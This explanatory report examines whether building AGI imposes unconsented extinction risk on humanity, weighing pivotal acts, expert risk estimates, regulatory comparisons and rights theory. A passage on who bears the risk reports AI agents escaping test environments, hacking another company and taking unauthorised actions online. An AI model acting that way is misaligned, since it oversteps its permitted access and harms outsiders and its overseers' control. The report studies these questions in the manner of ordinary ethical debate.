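# Is building AGI an unconsented imposition of risk on humanity, and what would follow if it is?

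## The argument, and three cases to test it on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary a little. For example, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* quotes OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". AI that far exceeds people is called superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies are competing to build such systems. In this report, "the builders" means these companies and the people who direct and fund them.

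Some of the people building AGI say it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Nobody has asked the people at risk for their consent. This raises the ethical question of whether building AGI wrongs the people it endangers and, if so, what others may do about it.

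One answer, the parity argument, is that building AGI already affects everyone without their consent, so people who want to stop the builders by some decisive step shouldn't be especially worried that the step would be "unilateral".

### Pivotal acts, and the complaint that they are unilateral

The argument arose as a reply in a debate about pivotal acts. Most people now use "pivotal act" to mean one decisive action that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI, and its proponents usually imagine someone using a powerful AI to carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, suggested "burn all GPUs" (the chips companies use to train AI). *We should think about the pivotal act again* returns to this example and raises the question of what would stop people from making new GPUs.

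The 2015 entry on the website Arbital originally defined a pivotal act as any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, whether it saved the world or destroyed it. An editor later narrowed the definition to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes people for stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter on that post replies that a delay can qualify if someone has a plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

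Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, describes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. The argument is that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it makes it safe but lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its AI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because a company could instead show its evidence to outsiders and help them regulate.

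An obvious objection to such a plan is that a handful of people would be deciding for everybody. Defenders sometimes answer that no competent worldwide body is steering the arrival of AGI, so the job falls to whoever can do it. A commenter under Critch's post argued that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour acting alone have mostly given up on persuading institutions such as the UN. Other defenders say that whoever acts should remove the danger and then return decisions about the future to some wider process, without imposing their own values.

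Both answers are consistent with the act being unilateral. So is the parity reply, which is that if it is wrong for a few people to settle everyone's fate, the builders are wrong to do so too. At least a dozen people told Critch in earnest that AGI labs should shut one another down by force. He reports their reason as a moral one, "given that AGI labs are bad", which goes further than the parity reply by making the labs' wrongdoing a justification for force.

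### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. By trying to build AGI, the builders raise every living person's chance of being killed. Whether this is so depends on how large the risk is, who creates it and who bears it.
2. The people in danger have not consented. An opponent might say that they consent through the law, the market or the ballot box. Or she might say that consent is beside the point because the risk is reciprocal, meaning that people impose it on one another in roughly equal kind and degree, as drivers do.
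3. Raising everyone's chance of death without their consent is a unilateral act on the world. The worry here is that inventors and governments change strangers' lives all the time, so the premise may prove too much.
4. Stopping the builders would also act on everyone without everyone's consent. This turns on what a halt would take away from people, and on whether leaving a danger in place is morally different from creating one.
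5. So, whichever course the world takes, some party acts on everyone without consent.

Three of the terms need defining. The first is risk imposition, which is conduct that raises another person's chance of being harmed, whether or not the harm follows. By ordinary moral standards, this can be wrong. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) says that someone who exposes another person to risk breaches a duty of care when she shows too little concern for that person's interests, and gives the example of a driver who has never had her brakes checked. She is negligent even if she hits nobody, but her fault lies in her carelessness. A driver with good brakes also imposes some risk, and few people would say that she wrongs anyone by driving to work. Premise 1 therefore doesn't show by itself that the builders wrong anybody. The argument also needs an account of when imposing a risk is wrong.

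Consent is informed, voluntary permission that a person could have refused to give. Almost no public decision meets this standard for everyone affected, which is why premise 4 looks plausible.

"Unilateral" is the most ambiguous word in the argument. It can mean that one party decides for everyone, that a party acts without authority from any recognised procedure, or that a party overrides other people by force. A company that trains a model within the law acts unilaterally only in the first sense, but one that wrecks its rivals' computers does so in all three. The argument fails if premise 3 relies on one sense and the excuse for wrecking the computers relies on another.

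The argument also has a gap before step 5. The builders could stop voluntarily, and then nobody would need to force anything on anyone. The dilemma is real only for outsiders facing builders that refuse to stop. So a builder can't excuse itself by saying "someone will act on everyone anyway, so it may as well be us", at least not while it is able to refrain.

### Two conclusions

People can draw two quite different conclusions from step 5 about countervailing action, which means anything done to stop or slow the builders, from a lawsuit or a statute to forcible shutdown.

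The weak conclusion is that being unilateral does not by itself rule out countervailing action. It needs only one further premise, that an objection can't help anyone choose between options if it applies equally to all of them, though it can if it applies more strongly to some. Even if the weak conclusion holds, it permits very little. Every other objection to a given plan still stands, for example that it is illegal, will probably fail, or will kill people. A plan is also harder to defend when better means are available. If a court can order a company to stop, the case for a private attack on that company is much weaker.

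The strong conclusion is that countervailing action against AGI's builders requires less evidence, expected benefit and authority than it would against a party that endangers nobody. This conclusion needs the further premises that the builders' conduct is wrong and that, by acting wrongly, they lose some of their protection against interference. It also requires an account of who gains the right to interfere. The police may stop a drunk driver at once, but it doesn't follow that a stranger may run him off the road, particularly with other cars nearby.

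*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) defends a related but less demanding position. It argues that general intelligence may be of uncertain or negative value in the long run, so those who want to build AGI must show that the risks are manageable. The paper states that this doesn't entail prohibition. Placing the burden of proof on the builders need not give anyone else new permission to act against them.

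### Who has said what

The numbered version is a reconstruction. The writers below assert parts of premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 and step 5 state what is implicit in the reply about pivotal acts, and the division into a weak and a strong conclusion is added for clarity.

By 2023 the consent complaint was familiar in online debate about AI risk. In one version, the builders are like a gambler who stakes a stranger's life on a bet that will make the gambler rich. On this view, even building an AGI that obeyed its makers perfectly could be an act of aggression, since it would let them remake the world for billions of people who'd had no say. The proposed remedy was to build specialised tools instead of AGI. This version was also an argument against pivotal acts, which the consent complaint is supposed to excuse, because a company that plans to take over the world in order to save it gives everyone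 else a reason to attack first.

*We are fighting a shared battle* states the first two premises almost in passing, saying that AI companies are happy to "impose significant risk on the rest of humanity" without consent. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, comes closest to stating the third in the Truthdig essay *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres accuses the companies of "unilaterally" building the technology "without the permission or consent of the people", and calls this tyranny. Torres asks readers to imagine the head of a Toronto fertilizer company announcing a compound that might spontaneously detonate and kill everyone in North America, and argues that the authorities would rush to arrest him.

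The analogy works only as far as the announcement is credible, and Torres bases the claim of danger on the chief executives' own forecasts. To show that people haven't consented, Torres cites polls, including a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 10% felt the reverse. Those figures show that AI is unpopular, but they don't measure what people think about a gamble on extinction, and people could like a technology without consenting to its risks. The remedies Torres names are shutting the companies down, putting their chief executives on trial, boycotts, protests and calls to elected representatives. A society or its citizens do all of these in the open, and Torres doesn't include a pivotal act among them.

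On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a public post. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had passed 150 million views when Fortune (2026) reported on it two days later. Most of it is about the danger and the race. Its claim nearest to premise 2, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* paraphrases it, is that private companies should not be making this decision alone. That claim is about who has the authority to decide, so Coxon could consistently accept a decision by governments that many individuals had never agreed to.

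His testimony is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but weaker evidence of misconduct. Axios notes that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of talking up the danger to raise their valuations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Coxon's answer that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His proposals were also moderate. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reports that he favoured agreements between American companies on the pace of development and thought a temporary moratorium worth considering. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our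 lives”* (2026) adds that he appealed to other researchers to call for different conditions.

Responding to the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport uses stronger language and calls the company's conduct a threat. That description seems wrong, whatever one thinks of the conduct. A person who makes a threat uses the prospect of harm to get something from the victim, whereas Hubinger was describing an outcome he wants to avoid. The difference matters for the strong conclusion, because people generally accept more forceful resistance to an aggressor than to someone taking chances with their lives.

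### Three cases

The numbers in the cases below are assumptions for illustration, not estimates. Fixing them keeps a disagreement about ethics from turning into one about forecasting. "Risk" means the chance that the race to build AGI ends in human extinction.

| Case | What happens | Who authorised it | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A company trains a new, more capable model | No one outside the company; the law permits it | Rises from 9% to 10% |
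| B | A treaty halts development for five years | The governments that sign | Falls from 10% to 4% |
| C | One firm uses its AI to disable its rivals | No one | Falls from 10% to 4% if it works, which it does half the time; the attempt carries a 3% catastrophe risk of its own |

Case A isolates one builder's effect on the risk. Suppose the extra percentage point is net of whatever rivals would have done anyway. Each living person's chance of death then rises by one percentage point, which means 80 million expected deaths among about eight billion people. The company can say that nine tenths of the danger was already there. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, doubts that this defence would calm most people, because their moral intuitions depend less on relative contributions than the defence requires. He is probably right about the public reaction, though whether the public would be right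 is a separate question. The company adds the same amount of risk whatever its share of the blame.

Case B starts from the 10% risk at which case A ends. Suppose the treaty holds and the 4% includes the risk after development resumes, which means researchers must have used the five years to reduce that risk. The cut of six percentage points saves 480 million lives in expectation. The treaty has as much authority as international decisions ordinarily get, but it still affects people who never agreed to it, including some who would have lived longer or better if AGI had come sooner. Premise 4 should be true of this case if it is true of any.

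Case C is a pivotal act in the loose modern sense, though the 4% risk that remains if it succeeds is hardly lasting safety. The figures below assume that the firm's own catastrophe would be as bad as extinction and could strike whether or not the attack succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, the attack leaves an average risk from the race of 7%, halfway between 4% and 10%. The firm's own 3% brings the total to about 9.8% (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07), against 10% if it does nothing. If the chance of success were below roughly 46%, the attack would make everyone less safe. The firm would also be exposing everyone to a new 3% risk without asking them, three times what the company in case A adds. Someone could accept both conclusions of the parity argument and still see almost no reason to let the firm go ahead.

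## Estimating the risk, and finding who creates it and who bears it

The 10% risk in the three cases is an assumption, but several people in the industry give figures close to it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects some of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

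Hubinger's estimate, from September 2026, has the clearest outcome and deadline. After writing that AI could kill all humans, he added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because a chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a weaker claim than a chance that it will. Axios took him to mean the odds of extinction, which is the natural reading. He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he rates the risk from today's models as low.

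Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes short of extinction, as does his 2023 range of 10–25%, which *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports as the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe". *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Amodei publicly agreed with a figure of about 10% in September 2026. That report is second-hand, and it attributes the figure to Coxon, whereas CBS News attributes it to Hubinger.

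Expert surveys cover yet other outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical precautions, five still did. But a catastrophe in this survey could be a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so these answers don't confirm Hubinger's estimate. The same paper cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century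 at roughly 3%.

| Who | When | Chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton | Quoted in September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Panel of Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years |
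| Forecasting tournament | Cited in 2026 | About 3% | Human extinction from AI | This century |

### What kind of numbers these are

All of these figures are judgements, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. Specialists also disagree enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

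Leaving aside the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, it helps to split an extinction forecast into three questions: whether anyone will build superintelligence in the period, whether people would then lose control of it, and whether it would then kill everyone. As an illustration, probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50% multiply to 10%. Sceptics usually dispute one of the three.

Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. A reader replied beneath the post, without giving a source, that in early 2026 the best models couldn't score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning that doesn't depend on language, and that by September they had completely solved it. Progress anywhere near that fast would be a reason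 to be less sure than Newport about the next few years, though a high score on one test is a long way from superintelligence.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, objects to the last part. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that he calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they rest on untestable assumptions about how everyone would die. He and his colleagues studied extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but found that all three routes need human action and that anyone attempting them would face severe constraints. This is good evidence against quick and easy extinction by AI systems like today's. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the fear is that such a system would be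 much better than people at getting round constraints.

Neither objection brings the risk close to zero unless the sceptic is very confident. If she lowers the first part of the forecast from 50% to 2% and keeps the others, the total is still 0.4%. To reach one in a million, she would have to put all three parts at 1%. She might instead refuse to give a number. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* recommends this, arguing that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics, which is a fair complaint about Hubinger's 10%. But if nobody can estimate the risk, the companies can't claim to know that it is acceptably small.

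### Hype and distraction

Other critics distrust the people giving the warnings. The Los Angeles Times suggests that Anthropic may be "doom-bragging", or advertising its product's power by calling it dangerous. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid questions about harms that already exist, and finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing.

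Big Technology answers that the warnings are terrible marketing, because politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses, which could cut the companies' revenue and spoil their share sales. It adds that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career. Axios reporters say that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, says that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

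The warnings are therefore probably sincere, but they could still be wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that insiders see models before the public does. That gives them better information about what AI can do, but not about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take jobs building it, which would push up the average risk estimate inside the companies. Lennard's complaint about distraction concerns what the public should worry about first, so it could be right even if the extinction risk were 10%.

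In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with enough safeguards and oversight, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. This is little help in estimating the probability, because companies list all sorts of risks when they sell shares, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also fits badly with the theory of doom-bragging, since Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, as Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the filing does establish that the company knows about the risk, which matters to any later judgement of its conduct.

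### The taxi driver at the bridge

If the risk is real but uncertain, how large would it have to be before a company should refrain from building AGI? Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so of course you would refuse.

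Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He finds three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The driver's passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The possible benefit and the possible loss are both vastly greater with AI. The driver also asks the passengers first, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

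That seems right about the odds and about consent, but not obviously right about the size of the stakes. Each passenger in the taxi faces a 1% chance of death in return for five minutes. Each person in case A faces the same chance in return for her share of whatever the new model brings, which might be a cure for her illness. The deaths of eight billion people would be far worse than the deaths of four, but that doesn't make the trade worse for each individual. A defender of the builders can accept everything in the taxi story and still say that AI is worth much more than five minutes.

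Computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2%. He doesn't think a risk below that is a good enough reason to stop developing AI. He reasons that humanity faces plenty of other dangers and that AI might save us from them.

Häggström won't state his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far above 10⁻³⁰, since even crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo, for example, helped to start the First World War. He also says his parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. A Faust parameter only measures what one person would accept, so even if a taxi driver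 comfortable with a 2% risk would jump the bridge, his passengers would still be entitled to object.

### Expected deaths, and risks that add up

Häggström also calculates expected deaths by multiplying the number of people who would die by the probability. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If the sum also counts people who might live in future, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶, the same risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths. Häggström now thinks counting future people is an impractical detour, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

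The company in case A adds one percentage point of risk, or 80 million expected deaths, ten thousand times as many as in Häggström's example. Either the extra risk comes to nothing or everyone is killed, so an actual death toll of 80 million is unlikely. But the worry about tiny probabilities hardly applies, because people routinely take a one-in-a-hundred chance seriously, as the taxi passengers did.

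Häggström's most useful warning is that the risk accumulates across releases. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning would allow 2% for GPT-6, for the next Claude and for every other company's next model. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 50% at the 35th release (49.3%), making extinction more likely than not. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require a risk of about 0.06% per release, or one in 1,700.

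The sum assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others, which isn't quite true. If the danger came from a flaw common to all models of a certain kind, surviving the first few releases would be good evidence that the rest were safe, and the total risk might stay near 2%. But surviving earlier releases is weaker evidence about newer models, because they are more capable. The uneventful release of GPT-5 didn't prove Häggström wrong either, since a release with a 2% risk would still end without disaster 98 times out of 100.

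### What other hazardous industries accept

Operators of nuclear plants also impose small risks of disaster on strangers, and regulators limit those risks. Wasil and colleagues summarise some of the rules. In the United States, a reactor must be designed so that damage to its core is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The regulator also limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. Under international standards for electronic safety systems, a failure is "frequent" if its chance is above one in 1,000 a year, and "incredible" if it is below one in ten million.

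A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year if it is spread evenly. That is ten times the rate at which a failure counts as frequent under the electronic standards, and about a hundred times the limit for core damage. Most core damage would kill far fewer people than extinction, and possibly nobody. Wasil and colleagues suggest one in 100,000 as an example of a limit on the risk of AI escaping human control, and the risk from the single company in case A is a thousand times higher.

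These comparisons show that the builders' own risk estimates are far above anything regulators allow elsewhere, but the rules won't transfer neatly to AGI. Engineers can test pumps and valves to find how often they fail, whereas nobody has failure rates for superintelligence. The risks allowed at single plants also add up, as Häggström describes. If 400 reactors all ran exactly at the limit, we should expect core damage at one of them about every 25 years.

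A rule can also set a threshold for the size of a harm. According to a hostile account in Zeteo, a draft bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Such a rule also needs to specify a probability, since many products have some remote chance of killing that many people.

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity in July 1945, is a famous precedent for risking all life on Earth. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Most thought it probably wouldn't, and three of the physicists investigated further. Their report found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling more work "highly desirable". Häggström complains that the project went ahead anyway, and sees a parallel in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, where the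 company wrote that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and acquire resources on its own but that more research was needed.

The comparison with Trinity is imperfect. Häggström dates the physicists' report to 1946, a year after the test, so nobody in 1945 could have ignored the warning in its last sentence, though the doubts behind it may well be older. The physicists also had a definite mechanism to calculate, and scientists now know that ignition was impossible. AI researchers have no comparable equation. But the Manhattan Project's physicists thought ignition very unlikely, while Hubinger thinks extinction is more than 10% likely, so if Trinity was reckless, building AGI is more reckless on his estimate.

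### One company's share

So far, "the risk" has mostly meant the combined risk from everyone's AI development. A single company can reply that it isn't responsible for all of that risk, and that if it stopped, someone else would build AGI anyway. In case A, the extra percentage point already accounts for what rivals would have done, so the reply doesn't reduce it. The question is how often real companies are in a situation like case A.

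Suppose there are two companies, either of which would create a 10% risk of extinction by itself. If one quits, the other carries on and the risk is still 10%, so each can truthfully say that it makes no difference. But if both quit, the risk disappears. Together they create all of it, so it isn't enough to ask what would happen if one company alone stopped. That question is useful to an employee thinking of resigning or a board deciding what to do, but it's the wrong one for a government that could stop both companies.

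A company that builds a dangerous model usually adds some risk even if a rival would have built one too. If the rival would have trained an equally dangerous model six months later, the first company has still taken away six months in which researchers might have made it safer. Its lead may also make the rival hurry. Fear that the wrong company would win has brought new companies into the race. Häggström recalls that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI began from distrust of OpenAI.

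Anthropic's position is stronger than "someone else will". In the CBS News report, Coxon says people there believe that no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". If Anthropic is more careful than the company that would take its place, its presence might lower the total risk, and then case A doesn't describe it. (Whether a good reason for racing would make it morally permissible to race is a separate question.) But at most one company can be the most careful, outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is, and Anthropic has billions of dollars at stake in believing that it is.

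The reply that "someone else would build it" also depends on what the other companies would do if they could all stop together. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all urged a slowdown, as Lennard notes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it won't slow down on its own. If the companies are taken at their word, each is continuing because the others are. Someone else would then build AGI if any one company stopped, but not if they all did. Häggström says that this kind of reasoning explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it. He compares it to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betrayal but both do better if they cooperate.

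People often say the same of China. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders probably don't want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do, and Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, makes a similar point in Common Dreams. Both may be right about what China's leaders want, but it is harder to know whether those leaders believe the danger is as great as Hubinger does. If they think AGI is safe, they don't have this reason to stop.

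### Who bears it

If AI kills everyone, people who never used it will die too. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most people would refuse to fly. A person who has never used a chatbot can't opt out of the risk from AGI in a similar way, and neither can a farmer in a country with no AI company.

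Children stand to lose the most. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of dying soon shortens the expected life of a child with 75 years ahead of her by about nine months, and that of someone with ten years left by about five weeks. The people building AGI are in danger too, which is a reason to think they aren't indifferent to it. But they also get the salaries, the shares and a say in how much risk to take.

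People outside the United States may not have a government that can inspect the models. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it hadn't shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies abroad, including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CBS News. The Institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw the same mismatch in AI risks generally. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with the risks.

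AI models have already harmed outsiders during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment when AI agents running on them hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, according to Big Technology. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments three times and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes these incidents and another, reported by the AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

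All of this happened during testing, so a company can expose strangers to a model before selling anyone access to it. Companies say they test models before deploying them, but Häggström had warned in 2025 that testing a model requires running it, and that it was wrong to pretend this was safe. His calculation about releases therefore leaves out the risk that arises before release.

Sceptics blame the people involved. The Los Angeles Times points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the fault lies with the humans who failed to build safe test conditions. Newport calls the experiments negligent. If they are right, the incidents are better evidence that the companies impose risks on outsiders, since carelessness is also what makes a driver with bad brakes blameworthy. The critics' account undermines the idea that the machines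 have minds of their own, but premise 1 of the parity argument doesn't depend on that idea.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computers but didn't try to kill anyone, and nothing about the attacks suggests that they could have held out against people determined to shut them down. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the companies' present behaviour. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown. The July attacks should raise anyone's estimate of how often companies lose track of what their systems are doing, but they should barely change estimates of whether such a system would kill everyone.

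## Deciding when a risk imposed without consent wrongs someone

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. If risky conduct wrongs people only when it harms them, the man hasn't wronged the stranger. But if every risk imposed without consent wrongs someone, it is wrong to drive to work or to cook on a gas stove in a block of flats, since either might kill a neighbour who never agreed to the risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because people who had to avoid all such risks could do almost nothing.

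The company in case A is a bit like the man with the revolver, since it imposes a one-in-a-hundred chance of death on people who may never hear about it. It is also a bit like the driver, since it is doing something useful and doesn't want anyone to die.

Asking for everyone's consent won't settle which comparison is better. Häggström discusses a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk. If every person affected by a project has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. If they have no veto, some of them can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be inappropriate to call that informed consent. *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) extends the problem to everyday actions. These have large effects in the distant future that nobody can foresee, so the usual rules against doing harm would absurdly imply that people should do as little as possible. Anyone who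 proposes a test strict enough to condemn the builders of AGI therefore has to explain why it doesn't condemn everyone else.

### Weighing the expected benefits

Under the simplest test, expected value, imposing a risk is wrong if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. Driving to work usually passes. Russian roulette fails because it creates a one-in-six chance of death for no good reason, and it would still fail if the gun had a million chambers. The test therefore allows everyday activities without having to name a level of risk that is always acceptable.

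In case A the expected harm is 80 million deaths. The company acts permissibly only if its model brings benefits that outweigh those deaths, counting only benefits the world wouldn't have had without it. The case doesn't specify how large the benefits are, so we can't tell whether the company meets this condition. If future people count too, the benefits must be far greater. Using the estimate of 10¹⁶ future people that Häggström mentions, one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 100 trillion lives. Better medicine for people alive today could hardly make up for that, so the company would have to argue that its model makes the distant future safer or better in some other way.

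It also matters who has to supply the missing figures. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* criticizes most work on AI ethics for asking how to make AGI safe while assuming that it is worth having. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses an approach by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that starts by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for ways humanity might survive. If regulators reasoned this way, a company would have to explain why people would survive its model, even if critics had not explained how it would kill them.

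The main problem with expected value is that it ignores who benefits and who bears the risk. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. If enough people have headaches, a utilitarian who adds up well-being has to let Ann die. In the same way, an AI company could justify endangering a farmer who has never used a computer by adding up small conveniences for billions of customers. The farmer could reasonably object that their convenience isn't a reason to risk his life.

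### A right not to be put at risk

Rights theorists start from the person in danger. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe says that Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, and treats whether she has harmed him as a further question. The philosopher David McCarthy explains cases like this with a right against the imposition of risk itself. That right also explains why the man with the revolver wrongs the sleeping stranger even if the gun doesn't fire.

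John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that Adam loses something even if he gets home unhurt, because risk takes away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, even walkers who never step on one have fewer safe routes. This account suits extinction risk unusually well, because nobody in case A can move away from the danger, while a person who lives beside a dangerous factory can at least try to.

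A right against every risk would forbid almost everything people do, so rights theorists have to weaken it. Judith Jarvis Thomson considered limiting the right to risks above a threshold. But this would allow someone to play Russian roulette on a stranger for fun if the gun had enough chambers. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who began the modern debate about risk and rights, suggested that roulette differs from driving because it produces nothing of value and isn't an ordinary, important part of people's lives. AI companies produce something of value, but training a model that might end the world hasn't been an ordinary part of anyone's life, at least until recently.

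Wherever the threshold belongs, it must be well below 1%. Most drunk drivers have far less than a 1% chance of killing any particular pedestrian, and a right that didn't protect Adam from Beth would hardly be worth having. The company in case A therefore infringes the rights of everyone alive.

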